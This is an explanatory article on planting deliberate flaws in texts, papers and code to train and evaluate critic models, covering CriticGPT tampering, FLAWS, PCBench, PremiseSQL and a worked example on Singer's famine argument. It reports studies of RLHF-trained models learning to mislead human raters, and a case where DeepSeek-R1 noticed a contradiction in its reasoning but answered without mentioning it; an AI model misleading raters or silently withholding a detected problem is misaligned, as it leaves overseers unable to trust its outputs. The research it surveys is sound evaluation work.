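# Planting deliberate flaws in arguments to train and test critic models

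## Why critics are tested with flaws planted on purpose

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that reads a text and describes what is wrong with it. The text can be an essay, a mathematical proof, a diagnosis with its reasoning written out, or a computer program. The critic writes in ordinary prose, usually a handful of comments, each attached to the passage it concerns. Developers build critics mostly to help people judge what other language models write. To train a critic or measure how good it is, they need texts whose errors they already know, and such texts are scarce. So researchers deliberately put an error into a text, record what they did, and check whether the critic reports it.

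Developers need critics because of the way they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. The result can only be as good as what the raters notice. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) points out that raters cannot be expected to spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. A model trained on their ratings may learn to write answers that look good but contain the kinds of error that people systematically overlook. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), this problem gets worse as models improve, because their mistakes become subtler.

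The volume of code adds to the difficulty. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) point out that coding systems now produce more code than people can review thoroughly. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a review model checks every change OpenAI's staff propose to the company's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. A positive reaction suggests that the developer found a comment useful, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer missed other bugs.

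There is a clear argument for expecting RLHF to mislead raters, but it is less clear how badly it does so in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with RLHF and asked paid evaluators to judge the answers under time limits of three to ten minutes. After training, the evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long passage and by 18.3 points on programming problems, while the models got hardly any better at the tasks. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to game. After correcting the bugs for one of the experiments and rerunning it, they found no support for the original claim. The percentages therefore deserve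 little weight, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, which is reason enough to want critics.

### What one planted flaw settles

Suppose a critic reads an essay in favour of free buses and returns five complaints. Without a complete list of the essay's errors, nobody can tell how many the critic missed. Checking whether the five complaints are right would take someone who knows transport economics an afternoon. In *FindTheFlaws*, a set of expert-annotated solutions to hard problems, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note that accurate labels for errors in long reasoning are expensive and slow to produce. Most earlier research therefore tested only whether a judge reached the right verdict on a whole solution.

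Suppose the fourth paragraph of the essay argues that every town in the survey that dropped its fares gained riders, and that Ardley, a town in the survey, dropped its fares and so gained riders. A researcher swaps the last two steps, so the paragraph now argues that Ardley gained riders and therefore must have dropped its fares. This inference is invalid, since a town can gain riders for other reasons. The researcher knows for certain that the essay contains this flaw, though it may contain others.

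The reversed inference is a planted flaw, an error that someone puts into a text on purpose and records. Papers also call these inserted bugs, injected errors, synthetic errors and perturbations. A natural flaw is one that the writer, human or model, made unintentionally. If the essay's survey covered only six towns, all of them rich, that might be a natural flaw. Researchers score the critic against the ground truth, which is the record of what is actually wrong with a text. For the bus essay, the record has one entry, the planted flaw. That entry is certain, but the record is incomplete because it leaves out any natural flaws, and most of the complications in this field follow from that.

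Detection means correctly reporting that the essay contains a flaw, and identification means reporting which flaw and where. A critic can do well at the first and poorly at the second. It might call the essay unsound because it objects to the small survey, or because essays about free public services tend to get bad marks, and never notice Ardley. Recchia and colleagues therefore score the two separately. Their collection includes arguments that reach the right verdict on whether a program works but give the wrong reason for it. They worry that a judge who is right for poor reasons is relying on shortcuts that will fail on harder problems. With a planted flaw, a researcher can check identification by comparing the critic's comment with a written description of the error.

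Recall is the share of the known flaws that the critic finds. If a researcher plants one flaw in each of a hundred essays and the critic identifies sixty, its recall is 60%. Precision is the share of the critic's complaints that are correct; the rest are false alarms. A critic can raise its recall by complaining more, but its precision then tends to fall. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues studied OpenAI's code critic, CriticGPT. They found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but that longer critiques also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks.

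Planted flaws help much less with measuring precision. If a critic raises a different objection, such as that a survey is too small, the record of the planted flaw does not show whether that objection is fair. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best reviewing system caught 71 of them and produced 512 comments in all, but nobody checked whether the remaining comments were right, so the test measured recall and not precision.

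Testing the critic on a clean twin, the same text without the planted flaw, partly solves this problem. If the critic accuses the original fourth paragraph of reasoning backwards, it has raised a false alarm, and no expert is needed to confirm that. But the twin is only guaranteed to be free of the planted flaw. If the critic objects to the survey in both versions, comparing them doesn't show whether the survey is any good.

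### Artificial errors before critic models

Since the 1970s, programmers have planted known bugs in software and used the share that testers find to estimate how many real bugs remain. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) used a similar method on people in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, testing 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, on papers with inserted errors. Among machine systems, those for grammar correction have the longest history of using planted errors.

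Researchers in grammatical error correction planted errors because they lacked training data. A program that marks grammatical errors learns from sentences in which a person has already marked them, and these are expensive to produce. Correct sentences are plentiful, and researchers who insert an error into one already know where it is. In 2006 Brockett and colleagues used hand-written rules to do this for singular and plural nouns, and later groups did it for prepositions and articles. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of the field, describes methods that range from deleting and transposing letters to copying the mistakes that learners make most often.

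*Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* (Rei, Felice and colleagues, 2017) describes two methods meant to generate errors of every type. The first collects pairs of wrong and corrected phrases from learners' exam scripts, such as "went shop" and "went shopping", and puts the wrong phrases into correct text. The second trains a translation system to turn correct English into learners' English. An older method produced "We am a well-mixed class", while the translation system produced "equals numbers of boys and girls", which a real student might well write.

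Rei and colleagues tested their detectors on real learners' writing that people had annotated. They scored them from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, giving precision twice the weight. Training on human annotations alone gave a score of 44.84, and adding errors from both methods raised it to 49.11, mostly by improving precision. The detector still found only 28% of the errors in the exam scripts.

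Two details from that work matter for critics. Clean text close in style and vocabulary to the exam scripts helped more than a larger amount of other text. Rei and colleagues also warned that naive methods produce errors unlike natural ones, which teach a detector misleading patterns. *Wronging a Right* (Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2018) used a neural network to learn and reproduce the distribution of natural errors. A human annotator who tried to pick out the artificial sentences reached an F1 score (the evenly weighted version of the same kind of measure) of at most 39.39 out of 100.

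Grammar was a favourable case because researchers could test directly on natural errors that people had already marked. Even so, people did not mark the same errors. One test set had two annotations of the same sentences, and Rei and colleagues' best detector scored 21.87 against one and 30.13 against the other. If the choice of annotation changes the score that much for verb endings and articles, we should expect at least as much trouble with arguments.

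### The 2022 self-critique study

Modern work on critics starts with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained language models on two jobs at once: summarising one aspect of a passage and criticising such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. The critic learned from comments people had written on model-written summaries, so it trained on natural flaws, and planted flaws came in later as a check.

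For the main experiment, the team took passages of up to 3,840 tokens, a little under 3,000 words, and obtained three summaries for each question. Their best model wrote one. A person wrote an honest one, then a third meant to mislead, with a flaw that would be hard to spot. Other people read the summaries and listed everything wrong with them. Half of them worked alone, while the rest saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click or edit them first. The team set no time limit and asked readers to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time.

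Readers with help found about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, help raised the share of cases in which readers found something to criticise from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

These numbers do not yet show that the critic helped, because a reader who sees eight plausible complaints may accept some that are wrong, and those raise the count too. From the counts alone, Saunders and colleagues could not tell a valid criticism of a poor summary from a misleading criticism of a good one. So they had the writers of the misleading summaries record the flaw they had intended, usually one per summary, and then check whether other readers had found it. Unaided readers found it 27% of the time and readers aided by the critic 45%, each figure give or take 5 points.

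The writers also judged the rest of the complaints. They accepted 73% of those from unaided readers and 71% of those from aided ones, while the average number of valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96. So the extra complaints were about as good as the others, at least according to the people who wrote the summaries. Their judgement is weaker evidence than the 27% and 45%, which rest on a description of a flaw the writer had planted.

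The unaided figure is also the study's clearest evidence that people miss errors. Summaries are not hard to check (OpenAI puts the time at about ten minutes) and the readers had no time limit, yet they missed nearly three quarters of the intended flaws without help and more than half with it.

The same person wrote the honest summary and the misleading one to answer the same question. But the two were separate pieces of writing, not copies that differed only in the flaw, so a difference in how readers treated them could come from any part of the text.

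The study also found that the models were better at telling that an answer was poor than at writing a critique that explained why, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Testing only whether a critic detects poor answers would not reveal the gap.

Saunders and colleagues needed neither planted flaws nor expert readers for a few toy tasks. When the task is to add two six-digit numbers, a short program can check every answer and critique. Planting flaws is useful for essays, summaries and much everyday code, where no such program exists but a person can still insert a specific error.

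### What planted flaws have to predict

In 2024 OpenAI applied the idea on a larger scale with CriticGPT. Most of the critic's training data came from a procedure the company called tampering, in which contractors inserted bugs into model-written code. OpenAI did this partly because raters agreed more often on which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. McAleese and colleagues list as a limitation that the inserted bugs were quite different from the errors language models make on their own.

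Researchers already know about the flaws they plant, so the method's value depends on whether a critic that finds them will also find natural flaws. How closely performance on the two must match depends on the use. Estimating how many errors a critic misses requires its recall on planted flaws to be close to its recall on natural ones. Choosing between two critics requires only that the one that scores better on planted flaws also does better on natural ones. For training, practice on planted flaws has to improve performance on natural ones, as it did in grammar correction.

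Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited an automatic checker that decides whether to show people the answers a language model has drawn from a database. In one test, they took correct answers and planted in them the failures that the checks were built to catch. Such a test can cover only failures the designers had thought of. On the system's own answers to 1,534 benchmark questions, the checker's overall score was a weak guide to correctness. A right answer outscored a wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the checker withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. Venkat and Anjali worry most about valid queries that answer a different question from the one the user asked.

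A database question usually has a right answer, so Venkat and Anjali could find out that their checker was failing. An argument about free will or the value of future lives may have no agreed answer to test against. Two competent philosophers can disagree about whether a step is a mistake, which makes a natural flaw hard to establish. Such disagreement also casts doubt on some planted flaws, because a planted flaw is certain only if everyone accepts that the step was sound before the edit and unsound after it. The reversed inference about Ardley easily meets that condition, but a premise about personal identity, made slightly stronger than the original author intended, may not.

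## Choosing the argument and the kind of flaw

Before writing a flaw, a researcher has to pick a text and decide which step in its reasoning to break. Both choices limit how sure the researcher can be that the label is correct.

### A sound text, or at least a sounder one

Most researchers start from work that has passed some expert check. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted errors only into papers accepted by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. This lowers the chance that a model finds a serious mistake the paper already had and has its correct answer scored as a miss. Acceptance is only a rough guarantee, since, as Xi and colleagues note, expert reviewers in controlled studies have missed major errors and recommended flawed papers.

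They also wanted recent papers, because a model that read the original during training could notice the edit from memory. A model that has read hundreds of discussions of a famous ethics paper may flag a changed premise just because the wording is unfamiliar.

For many texts, nobody can certify that the original is sound. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having a model compare two versions of a text and pick the sounder one. The originals are descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers, and each copy has one added methodological flaw, which typically changes about 2% of the words. The original can have other faults, because the copy shares them, and the label is correct as long as the copy is worse in the respect that was edited. In a sample that graduate students in the field checked by hand, 14% of the pairs failed even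 this weaker condition. The comparison is also easier than a critic's usual job, because a model that sees both versions does not have to find the suspicious passage.

### Breaking a link that matters

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, first picked sentences from AI papers at random and had a model rewrite the surrounding paragraph so that it contradicted the rest of the paper. Some contradictions affected a claim in the abstract and others a minor implementation detail, and these should not count equally. So they had a model draw a graph of each paper, linking its claims to the evidence, methods and theorems behind them. Each item's distance is the number of links on the shortest path to a main claim, so main claims have distance 0. They then planted one contradiction at each distance, which gave 1,164 across 257 papers.

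Review systems caught fewer contradictions as the distance grew. The best system, built by Teo and colleagues, caught over 70% of those at distance 0. Teo and colleagues take the decline as support for using distance to measure how serious a flaw is. The decline may also occur because papers tend to repeat their main claims in several places, so a contradiction at distance 0 clashes with more sentences and is easier to notice. A flaw that is easy to find need not be serious, and a benchmark that mixes distances without recording them leaves open both how serious its flaws are and how easy they are to find.

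For programming problems, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, score how much each condition in the problem matters before deleting one. For a condition *p*, and for the program *C* that a model writes in response, the score is

importance(*p*) = α·Δ(*p*) + β·I(*p*; *C*) + γ·Σ interaction(*p*, *q*)

where α, β and γ are weights. Δ(*p*) is the probability that the program is correct with the condition present, minus the probability without it. I(*p*; *C*) measures how far knowing the condition reduces uncertainty about the program. The last term adds up, over every other condition *q*, how much the pair contributes beyond what each contributes alone. They delete the condition that ranks second, presumably because the loss of the most important one would be too obvious. An essay has no test suite, so nobody can estimate these probabilities for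 an argument about free buses. The question behind the formula still applies, which is whether the conclusion would survive without this premise.

### Kinds of flaw and how certain each can be

The simplest flaw to plant is a false statement of fact. For example, the essay on free buses could be changed to claim that diesel buses emit no carbon dioxide. This is easy to check in a reference work, so the label is very unlikely to be wrong. But a critic that knows the fact can catch the error without following the argument. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, make this objection to earlier tests, in which a model could spot an error in a standard formula mostly from memory. The essay's argument must also depend on the false statement. If nothing in the essay depends on emissions, the error doesn't weaken the argument.

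A critic can find a contradictory premise without outside knowledge. Suppose the second paragraph of the essay states that Ardley stopped charging fares in 2019, and the fifth states that Ardley has always charged them. The text shows that one of the two sentences is wrong, but not which one. The record will list only the inserted sentence as the flaw. A critic that blames the other sentence has found the same problem, so the scoring should accept its answer.

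A researcher can be certain that a step is invalid if they can describe a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, which is easy for the reversed inference about Ardley. But a statement elsewhere in the essay can supply the missing premise. If the essay had claimed earlier that no town gains riders without dropping its fares, the reversed inference would be valid, so the researcher has to check the whole text.

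Catching an invalid step can also require remembering distant passages. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted four kinds of error in papers from eight fields: altered mathematics, false claims, faulty reasoning, and mistakes in experimental design or analysis. One of their systems reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. It caught 68.4% of the faulty reasoning, compared with 36.8% for a model that read the whole paper in response to a single prompt. Detection of altered mathematics, which a reader can often check without referring to other passages, improved less.

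A flaw is harder to label when it depends on a word changing meaning partway through the argument. Suppose an essay argues that because buses in Ardley are free, the council needn't fund them. If "free" means that riders pay nothing, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means that nobody pays, the premise is false. A researcher who can write out both readings and show that the argument fails on each can safely label it as flawed. But a charitable reader can often find a third reading on which the argument works.

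Among recent benchmarks, *RFEval* (2026) comes closest to covering equivocation, in which a word changes its sense partway through an argument. Its list of flaws for a model to write into a piece of reasoning includes confusing two similar concepts, such as correlation and causation. Indirect evidence from *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that flaws of meaning are hard to produce on demand. A model planted flaws in questions that people ask databases, and an automatic checker passed 80% of the questions meant to contradict themselves but only 17% of those meant to be ambiguous. Ambiguous questions differ from equivocation, but in both cases the researcher has to show that two readings are possible.

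An overclaimed conclusion asserts more than the evidence supports. The bus essay has evidence that every surveyed town that dropped its fares gained riders, and an edit might change the conclusion to say that any town that drops its fares will gain riders. The label is reliable when the text contains all the evidence and a reader can see what it covers. It becomes doubtful when it depends on how much evidence is enough. Dycke and Gurevych found, when they checked their own edits, that their annotators disagreed over changes as small as inserting the word "significant", which some readers take as a statistical claim and others as ordinary emphasis.

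The remaining kind of flaw is a deleted premise or condition. If the sentence "Ardley dropped its fares" is deleted, the essay still contains the claim that towns that dropped their fares gained riders and the conclusion that Ardley gained riders. Most readers will supply the missing sentence without noticing. In their programming benchmark, Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a formal test, which requires that the complete problem have exactly one valid answer and that this no longer hold after the deletion. Arguments in prose seldom allow such a test, because a reader may reasonably think that the premise was too obvious to state.

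Deletions are still attractive because they are hard to catch. Litvak turned to them after models found nearly all of a first set of errors, and the seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. Models, like people, fill in what is missing. Lin and colleagues classified 8,000 cases in which a model had failed to object to a flawed question, and in 73% of them the model had silently added an assumption that made the question answerable.

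### Breaking the logic of research papers

Flaws that can be identified with certainty from the text alone are the natural choice for testing reasoning, and Dycke and Gurevych based a study on them. They asked whether systems that write reviews of research papers react when a paper's reasoning is flawed.

To do this they needed a definition of sound reasoning that a program could apply. They describe a paper as a hierarchy, with the contributions it claims, called findings, at the top. Each finding rests on conclusions, each conclusion rests on results, and the results rest on the method that produced them. A finding is sound if and only if all its conclusions are sound and together support it. The same rule applies to a conclusion and its results. A result is sound if the method follows good practice and could plausibly have produced it. They also assume that the hierarchy lists only what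 is necessary, so breaking any single link makes the finding unsound, and the researcher can label it unsound without judging the rest of the paper.

They took papers that major AI and language-processing conferences had accepted, 133 in the end, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extract each hierarchy and edit it. The edits came in three types, each at a different level:

- An edit to a finding turns a correlation into a cause, reverses the direction of a cause, or removes a condition under which the finding holds.
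- An edit to a conclusion adds something that the experiments never showed. One paper reported that a method raised accuracy on a mathematics test by 5%, and the edited version adds that an even greater gain of 7% was possible.
- An edit to a result weakens or negates it and leaves the conclusion standing. In one paper a model's consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

The model then carried each change through the text, tables and captions, which gave 391 papers with broken logic.

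Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions with harmless changes. They switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, added small language errors, or rearranged the layout. These versions serve as a control because an automatic reviewer rarely writes the same review of two nearly identical papers. If broken logic changes a review no more than a harmless edit does, the reviewer has not responded to the logic.

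The study compared the review of each edited paper with the review of the original by the number of comments on research logic, the share of positive statements and the overall score. When an edit breaks a paper's logic, a competent reviewer should comment more on soundness, make a smaller share of positive statements and give a lower score. For each reviewer and measure, a statistical model that accounted for multiple versions of the same paper tested whether broken logic had a different effect from harmless edits.

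Broken logic had no significant effect on any of the three measures for any of the 12 reviewers tested. The result closest to significance was the share of positive statements from a reviewer built on a small DeepSeek model, with a p-value of 0.011 before correction for the number of reviewers and 0.068 after.

To check that their measures could detect a reaction to planted flaws, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer. For every version of a paper, it paraphrased the same review of the original. If the version had broken logic, it also added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. All three measures clearly detected these changes. Dycke and Gurevych also calculated the difference between each reviewer's reactions to broken logic and to harmless edits, divided by the ordinary variation under harmless edits. The artificial reviewer scored 1.70 and the best real one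 0.13.

This is good evidence that the reviewers did not react strongly, but weaker evidence that they noticed nothing. The real reviewers were far less consistent than the artificial one. Their reviews of harmlessly edited papers shared only about a quarter to a little over half of their points with the reviews of the originals. With that much variation, one sentence correctly identifying a flaw could easily go undetected. Some edits may also have done little damage, since a conclusion about consistency might still hold with a score of 0.807. Annotators judged that about 90% of a sample of the edits did compromise the paper's soundness, though they agreed only weakly with one another on this question.

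The models are also old by now. The newest were GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and Dycke and Gurevych ran the commercial models between May and July 2025. Newer models find more planted flaws, at least when asked to name or recognise them. In Xi and colleagues' test, GPT-5 was the best of five models and included the error among its ten best guesses for 39.1% of papers. Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, inside the system that keeps a running summary, caught 71.6% of their errors. The two figures come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't measure progress.

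Ebadian and colleagues compared models on the same test, counting an answer as correct only if the model chose the sounder experiment whichever version came first. Guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored about 43% and its later Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The gap may overstate the newer model's advantage, because the benchmark leaves out items that a panel of models found easy, which lowers the scores of the models on the panel. The models sometimes preferred the flawed version because it described its procedure in more detail or followed common practice.

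The improvement isn't uniform, as Opus 4.8 caught 52 of Litvak's 100 errors while the older Opus 4.6 caught 59. None of these studies measures whether a whole review becomes harsher when the logic is broken, so they don't show whether current models would pass Dycke and Gurevych's test.

### Telling a model to look, or leaving it to notice

Part of the trouble may be that nobody asked the reviewers to hunt for errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured how much asking matters. Their benchmark, PCBench, consists of 1,200 mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty, from school word problems to olympiad questions. GPT-4.1 planted the flaws in four ways:

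| Method | What goes into the problem |
|---|---|
| Contradictory premise | A statement that clashes directly with one already there |
| Contradictory inference | An altered version of something that follows from several premises together |
| Flawed solution to complete | A partial solution with a wrong step, which the model has to continue |
| Irrelevant question | A full solution with errors, followed by a question about something else in it |

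In one example, a girl uses a quarter of a skein of yarn, a skein holds 364 yards, and she uses 182 yards. No two of these statements conflict, but all three together do, because a quarter of 364 is 91.

Each problem came in a sound version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check the premises and report any errors. Without the instruction, the 15 models reported the flaw in 4.0% (OpenAI's o4-mini) to 40.5% (DeepSeek-V3) of cases. With it, the range was 53.5% to 77.9%, and o4-mini rose to 74.2%. So most of the models could find many of the flaws but did not report them unless asked.

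Models sometimes detected a flaw without reporting it. On the yarn problem, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning returned to the conflict repeatedly and at one point identified it as a contradiction. The model then chose 182 yards and gave a total without mentioning any difficulty. A critic's unprompted score therefore measures both its ability to detect flaws and its tendency to report them.

The results also depended on the kind of flaw. When models had to notice flaws on their own, they did best on direct contradictions, where DeepSeek-V3 scored above 55%, and less well on contradictions that they had to derive. They did worse still when a question about something else distracted them, and worst when they had to continue a flawed solution. DeepSeek-V3 also reported fewer flaws in harder problems, from about 48% in the easiest to 29% in the hardest, though it still had the highest rate on the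 hardest problems among the top models that Li and colleagues compared by difficulty.

PCBench has a gap in its design. Li and colleagues gave the instruction to check for errors only with flawed problems, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. *PremiseSQL*, which comes partly from the same group, closes the gap with 1,800 flawed database questions and their 1,800 sound originals. Lin and colleagues put all of them to 16 newer models under three instructions, with these average results:

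| Instruction to the model | Flawed questions it recognised as flawed | Sound questions it accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|
| Write the database query | 32% | (not asked) |
| The question may contain errors | 67% | 83% |
| The question does contain errors | 93% | 32% |

Telling a model that a flaw exists, then, makes it report flaws in sound arguments too. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports the same pattern for questions that rest on false factual assumptions. Under an ordinary prompt, a model challenged none of the false assumptions. When told to challenge false premises, it objected to 74% of the false ones and 57% of the sound ones, in one case denying that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic.

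Newer models notice somewhat more without help. In *PremiseSQL*, unprompted detection rose from 26% for GPT-5.4 to 42% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result, 49%. *RPCBench* (2026), which plants flawed premises in requests for recommendations, reports an average of 52% across 11 models and finds that a model that notices a flaw can usually locate it.

The ranking of flaws by difficulty has also held up. When the models in *PremiseSQL* were told that a question might contain errors, they detected 97% of the questions that contradicted themselves, 61% of those that lacked a necessary condition and 24% of the ambiguous ones. A critic will therefore score much higher on a benchmark made up mostly of contradictions than on one made up of ambiguities and missing conditions. Contradictions are also the easiest kind to label with certainty, so a researcher who cares only about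 clean labels will tend to build an easy test.

### Three flaws in Singer's argument

Peter Singer's article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) argues that people in rich countries ought to give much more to famine relief than they do. Its core, cut down to a single gift, goes like this:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If a person can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, that person ought to do it.
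3. A small gift to a relief agency prevents some of this suffering and death.
4. A small gift costs a well-off giver little, and so nothing of comparable moral importance.
5. So a well-off person ought to make a small gift.

Singer goes further, arguing that people should keep giving until giving more would mean sacrificing something of comparable importance. Philosophers have disputed premise 2 for half a century, so nobody can certify the argument as sound. But the conclusion follows from the premises, and a researcher can use the weaker standard from *Tampered ML*, which only requires the edited version to be worse than the original in the respect the edit changed.

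One kind of flaw is a false premise, which has to be one that records can settle. For example, the researcher changes premise 3 to "No gift to a relief agency has ever gone to waste, so a small gift is certain to prevent some of this suffering and death." There are many documented cases of stolen or spoiled aid, and any one of them refutes this, so the label is beyond dispute. The argument is still valid, but a critic can catch the error knowing only that aid sometimes goes missing. If premise 3 instead claimed that most aid does more harm than good, the label would depend on a question that economists still debate.

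The next flaw is a condition deleted from premise 2, which leaves "If a person can prevent something bad, that person ought to do it." This is much stronger than what Singer wrote. Taken literally, it requires a person to give up a leg to spare a stranger a headache, which hardly anyone would accept. Yet conclusion 5 still follows, and premise 4 is no longer needed to reach it. A defender can also make the shortened premise quite plausible by reading "ought" as "has some reason to". The researcher can prove that the new text differs from Singer's and claims more. But calling the new premise a mistake is a moral judgement, so the label is open to dispute even if most readers would agree with it.

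If all of premise 4 were deleted and premise 2 left intact, the conclusion would no longer follow, because the text would not show that the donor gives up nothing of comparable importance. That is logically certain, but many readers would think the missing premise too obvious to need stating.

Finally, the slide from each gift to all of them. The researcher keeps premises 1 to 4 and replaces the conclusion with two steps:

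- So all the small gifts that a well-off person could make together cost that person little.
- So a well-off person ought to make all of them.

The first of these steps is invalid. A £20 gift costs someone who earns £30,000 very little, but a thousand such gifts cost £20,000. No reading of Singer's principle repairs the step, and readers can see that it fails whether or not they accept the original premises. The label is beyond dispute, and unlike the label on the false premise, readers can check it using only the text and arithmetic. It applies only to the step, because someone might have other grounds for believing that well-off people ought to give away most of what they have.

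How certain we can be of the flaw depends on the wording. It is clear here because premise 4 is about *a* gift and the new step is about all the gifts *together*. If the researcher had written "small gifts cost a well-off person little" in both places, meaning each gift the first time and the total the second, the flaw would be a shift in meaning. A charitable reader could then take the phrase to mean each gift both times and find nothing wrong.

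A critic could also come close to the flaw without finding it. The best-known objection to Singer is that his argument demands too much, and a model could raise it from memory against either version. To get credit for finding the slide, the critic has to say that a small cost for each gift does not make the total small.

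## Writing the flaw and checking it

A careful person can write the slide from one gift to a thousand gifts by hand. A training set for a critic needs thousands of flaws, so researchers have to decide who will write them and how much checking each one gets. There are four main ways to produce a flaw:

| How | Cost | Subtlety | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid person edits a sound text | High for every flaw | High if the person has to get the flaw past a critic | The flaw differs from the mistakes that models make |
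| A model edits a sound text on instruction | Low per draft, but most drafts may be unusable | Uneven, with many obvious flaws | The edit is superficial, or is no error at all |
| An expert revises a model's faulty draft | High for every flaw | Close to that of natural flaws | The draft contains other errors that nobody recorded |
| Researchers train a model to write errors that pass | High at first, then low | Grows during training | The flaws become hard but unrealistic |

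### Paying people to plant bugs

OpenAI paid people to write the flaws for CriticGPT, in the procedure it calls tampering. McAleese and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A contractor takes a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, and edits the code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. The contractor writes a comment explaining the bug, as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. A critic model writes several critiques of the edited code, and the contractor checks whether they mention the bug.
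4. If at least one critique in three misses the bug, the contractor submits it. Otherwise they make it subtler and try again.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that returns a given number of empty lists. The contractor changed it to repeat a single empty list that many times. The output looks the same, but adding an item to one list now adds it to all of them. The contractor explained this in a comment.

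The rule in step 4 still lets through many bugs that the critic usually catches. A critic that catches a certain bug 80% of the time will catch it three times in a row only about 51% of the time, so nearly half the time the contractor can submit the bug unchanged. OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule, but McAleese and colleagues found that working against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the research team and for the critics. OpenAI updated the critic twice over several months of collection, so some bugs had to get past ChatGPT and others past an early CriticGPT. The token counts that McAleese and colleagues report imply about 7,300 tampered answers.

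If critic A helps select bugs this way, the set will contain more of the bugs A misses, so A will look worse than it should compared with a critic that misses different bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also compared the planted bugs with natural ones that raters had noticed in ordinary ChatGPT answers. The planted bugs were more severe on average, and reviewers were less likely to write a comprehensive critique of code that contained them. But raters had already caught all the natural bugs in this comparison, so it doesn't show that planted bugs are harder than natural ones in general.

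### Starting from a model's own mistake

An expert can also begin with a text that a model got wrong, as with the expert-revised solutions in *FindTheFlaws*. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, built a benchmark that allows a direct comparison between flaws of different origin. Every version uses the same programming tasks and the same tests, and only the source of the bug differs:

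- Annotators make one to four small edits to a correct program, imitating realistic slips such as a wrong constant or a loop that stops one step early.
- GPT-5 mini attempts the task, the researchers keep a program that runs but fails a test, and annotators edit it while keeping it runnable and wrong.
- Two weaker models attempt the task, and the researchers keep their failed programs unedited.

The reported gains imply that the best repair model fixed about half of the bugs that people helped create but only about a fifth of the unedited model errors. In OpenAI's comparison, by contrast, planted bugs were harder. The two results don't really conflict, because repairing a program is a different task from criticising it, and OpenAI's natural bugs were ones that people had found. A program that a weak model got wrong may also need rewriting throughout, while a planted bug needs a few small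 corrections.

Unlike a clean original, the expert's draft can contain mistakes by the model that nobody has recorded. A failed test shows that a program has at least one mistake, but not how many. An essay has no such test, so the expert has to find all the model's mistakes to complete the record, which is the work that planting flaws was supposed to avoid.

### Prompting a model: the FLAWS pipeline

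Prompting a model to write the flaws is much cheaper. Xi and colleagues automated the whole process for *FLAWS*, starting from 623 papers accepted by ICML in 2025. They ran it twice, once with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the errors and once with GPT-5.

The model first reads a paper and lists its main claims that evidence could disprove, then writes one error that undermines each claim. Xi and colleagues start from claims because a fixed list of error types may not suit every paper, and an error that undermines a central claim is certain to matter. The model is prompted to write a conceptual mistake that the paper's authors might have made and that a reader can find from the text alone. It may edit several passages to keep the paper consistent, and must explain what it did. With early prompts, the models sometimes wrote only superficial or stylistic mistakes, and they occasionally refused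 to write false science.

One of the papers is about reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. A conference gives each reviewer a score for each paper, and a high score makes the assignment more likely. The score is half of *T*, a measure of how well the paper matches the reviewer's expertise, and a bid doubles it. Gemini changed this so that a bid adds 0.1 instead. When *T* is 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets, a bid originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52, but after the edit the score rises only to 0.36. The paper concludes that colluders can be assigned up to 30% of their group's papers, which is hard to believe if bids have so little effect.

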